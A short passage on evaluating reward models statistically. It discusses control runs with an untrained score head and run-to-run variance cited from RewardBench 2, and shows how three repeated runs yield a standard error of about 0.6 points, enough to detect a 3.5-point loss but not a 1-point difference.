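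A control run with an untrained score head would show how much of the improvement comes from the training procedure. In one of Fan and colleagues' experiments, most of it did. Repeated runs also matter because scores vary between runs, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points suggested by the two repeated settings in RewardBench 2. With three runs per candidate, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. That is small enough to detect a 3.5-point loss like the one from switching to Llama Instruct, but not to confirm a 1-point difference.
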